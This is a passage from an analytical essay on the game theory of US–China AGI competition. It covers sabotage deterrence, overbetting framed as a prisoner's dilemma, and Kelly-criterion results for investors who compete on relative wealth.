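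In Tan's example, a state that deploys AGI worth 16 while its rival waits expects to gain 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 2. If the rival might destroy the project after the state has paid for it, a two-thirds chance of successful sabotage would eliminate that gain. If the prize were 100 instead of 16, the chance would have to be about 98%. Sabotage therefore has to be very reliable to deter a state that expects AGI to be enormously valuable.

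The rival also has to be willing to carry out the threat. In the example, it would lose 5 on average by letting the other state deploy. If an attack had a 10% chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 100, its average loss from attacking would be 10, so the threat would not be credible even if the attack was sure to succeed. A larger shared catastrophe would make the threat more credible because the rival would lose more by doing nothing.

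The main objection is that sabotage could become routine or escalate into war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but that the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. The possibility of preemptive strikes and sudden "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry less stable. The paper also finds that cooperation could become possible as the shared risks from AI grow.

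Governments would also have to distinguish a dash for dominance from ordinary progress. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, more transparency about data centres, and building data centres far from cities. They also say that setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects are problems with no neat technical solution. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy could conflict with this kind of deterrence, because making American AI harder to disrupt would also make it harder for China to deter an American dash.

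### Overbetting as a prisoner's dilemma

A rival can also affect how much a country spends. Goertzel argues that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma over the size of their bets. A country that bets cautiously while its rival bets heavily may avoid a financial crash but lose the strategic contest. Both would be better off betting less, but neither is willing to cut first. Goertzel adds that nobody manages the total bet, because each company judges its risk against its own balance sheet, even though the companies' bets are closely correlated.

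Suppose winning the contest is worth 100, and each country has an even chance if they bet equally. A country that bets heavily while the other is cautious wins 80% of the time, but heavy betting causes expected financial damage of 20.

| Country's bet | Rival bets cautiously | Rival bets heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 20 |
| Heavy | 60 | 30 |

Each country bets heavily and ends up with 30 instead of 50. But if the expected damage were above 30, caution would be better whatever the rival did. Unlike a shared AI catastrophe, a financial crash mainly hurts the country that overbet, so its size still matters when that country compares betting heavily with caution. A government that took the danger of a crash more seriously would have good reason to bet less, even in a race.

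Goertzel also draws on contest theory, the branch of economics that studies races and tournaments, to argue that two evenly matched rivals will together spend almost the entire value of the prize. That depends on how spending affects the result. If the bigger spender always wins, the two together spend the full value on average. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half.

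China's much lower spending doesn't fit Goertzel's theory well. The shortage of chips may explain part of it, but a country that saw a heavy bet as its only safe choice would presumably try harder to match American spending.

### Betting to stay ahead

Even without a prisoner's dilemma, a country might bet differently if it wanted to be richer than its rival rather than as rich as possible. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 2011) considers two investors who start with equal capital, each wanting only to finish with more than the other.

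A plain Kelly bettor can do badly against a rival over a single round. With the earlier 60% coin, a rival who stakes 21% instead of the Kelly stake of 20% finishes ahead whenever the coin lands heads, which is 60% of the time. Bell and Cover therefore let investors randomise their starting capital through a fair gamble. If the Kelly bettor first exchanges one unit for a random amount between 0 and 2, with every amount equally likely, no rival can finish ahead more than half the time. This is because the ratio of any rival's return to the Kelly return has an expected value of at most 1, and the chance that the random amount is below that ratio is at most half the ratio.

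Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extend this to many other ways of comparing two investors' wealth, and conclude that there is no essential conflict between doing well in the short run and in the long run. But a country would be reckless to take the preliminary gamble, because it would have a 5% chance of losing more than 90% of its capital. The gamble makes sense only for someone who cares about finishing ahead and not at all about the size of a loss.

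Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, study an investor who wants the largest possible share of the wealth they and a rival hold together. They find that an investor who deviates from the Kelly bet in the same direction as the rival should never deviate further than the rival does. If the rival bets slightly more or less than Kelly, an investor who starts with more than half the wealth should deviate in the same direction, and one who starts with less than half should deviate in the opposite direction. The table applies their formula to one round with the 60% coin.

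| Investor's starting share of combined wealth | Best stake if the rival stakes 10% | Best stake if the rival stakes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 16% | 24% |

A richer investor protects its lead by betting much as its rival does, so that both gain or lose together, while a poorer investor can catch up only by betting differently. A small country whose much richer rival is overbetting does best to bet very little and gain ground if the rival's bet fails. Two equally rich countries should both stay at about the Kelly stake. Wanting to be richer than a rival is therefore a poor reason to overbet.

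These results assume that the size of a bet doesn't change the odds. In a race for AGI, spending more may raise the chance of finishing first, so Goertzel's argument could still hold.

A country that thinks only about its relative position can also end up poor. *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (2019) gives an example in which the best strategy for relative wealth lets an investor's actual wealth shrink towards zero. The investor could have kept its money by staying out of the market.
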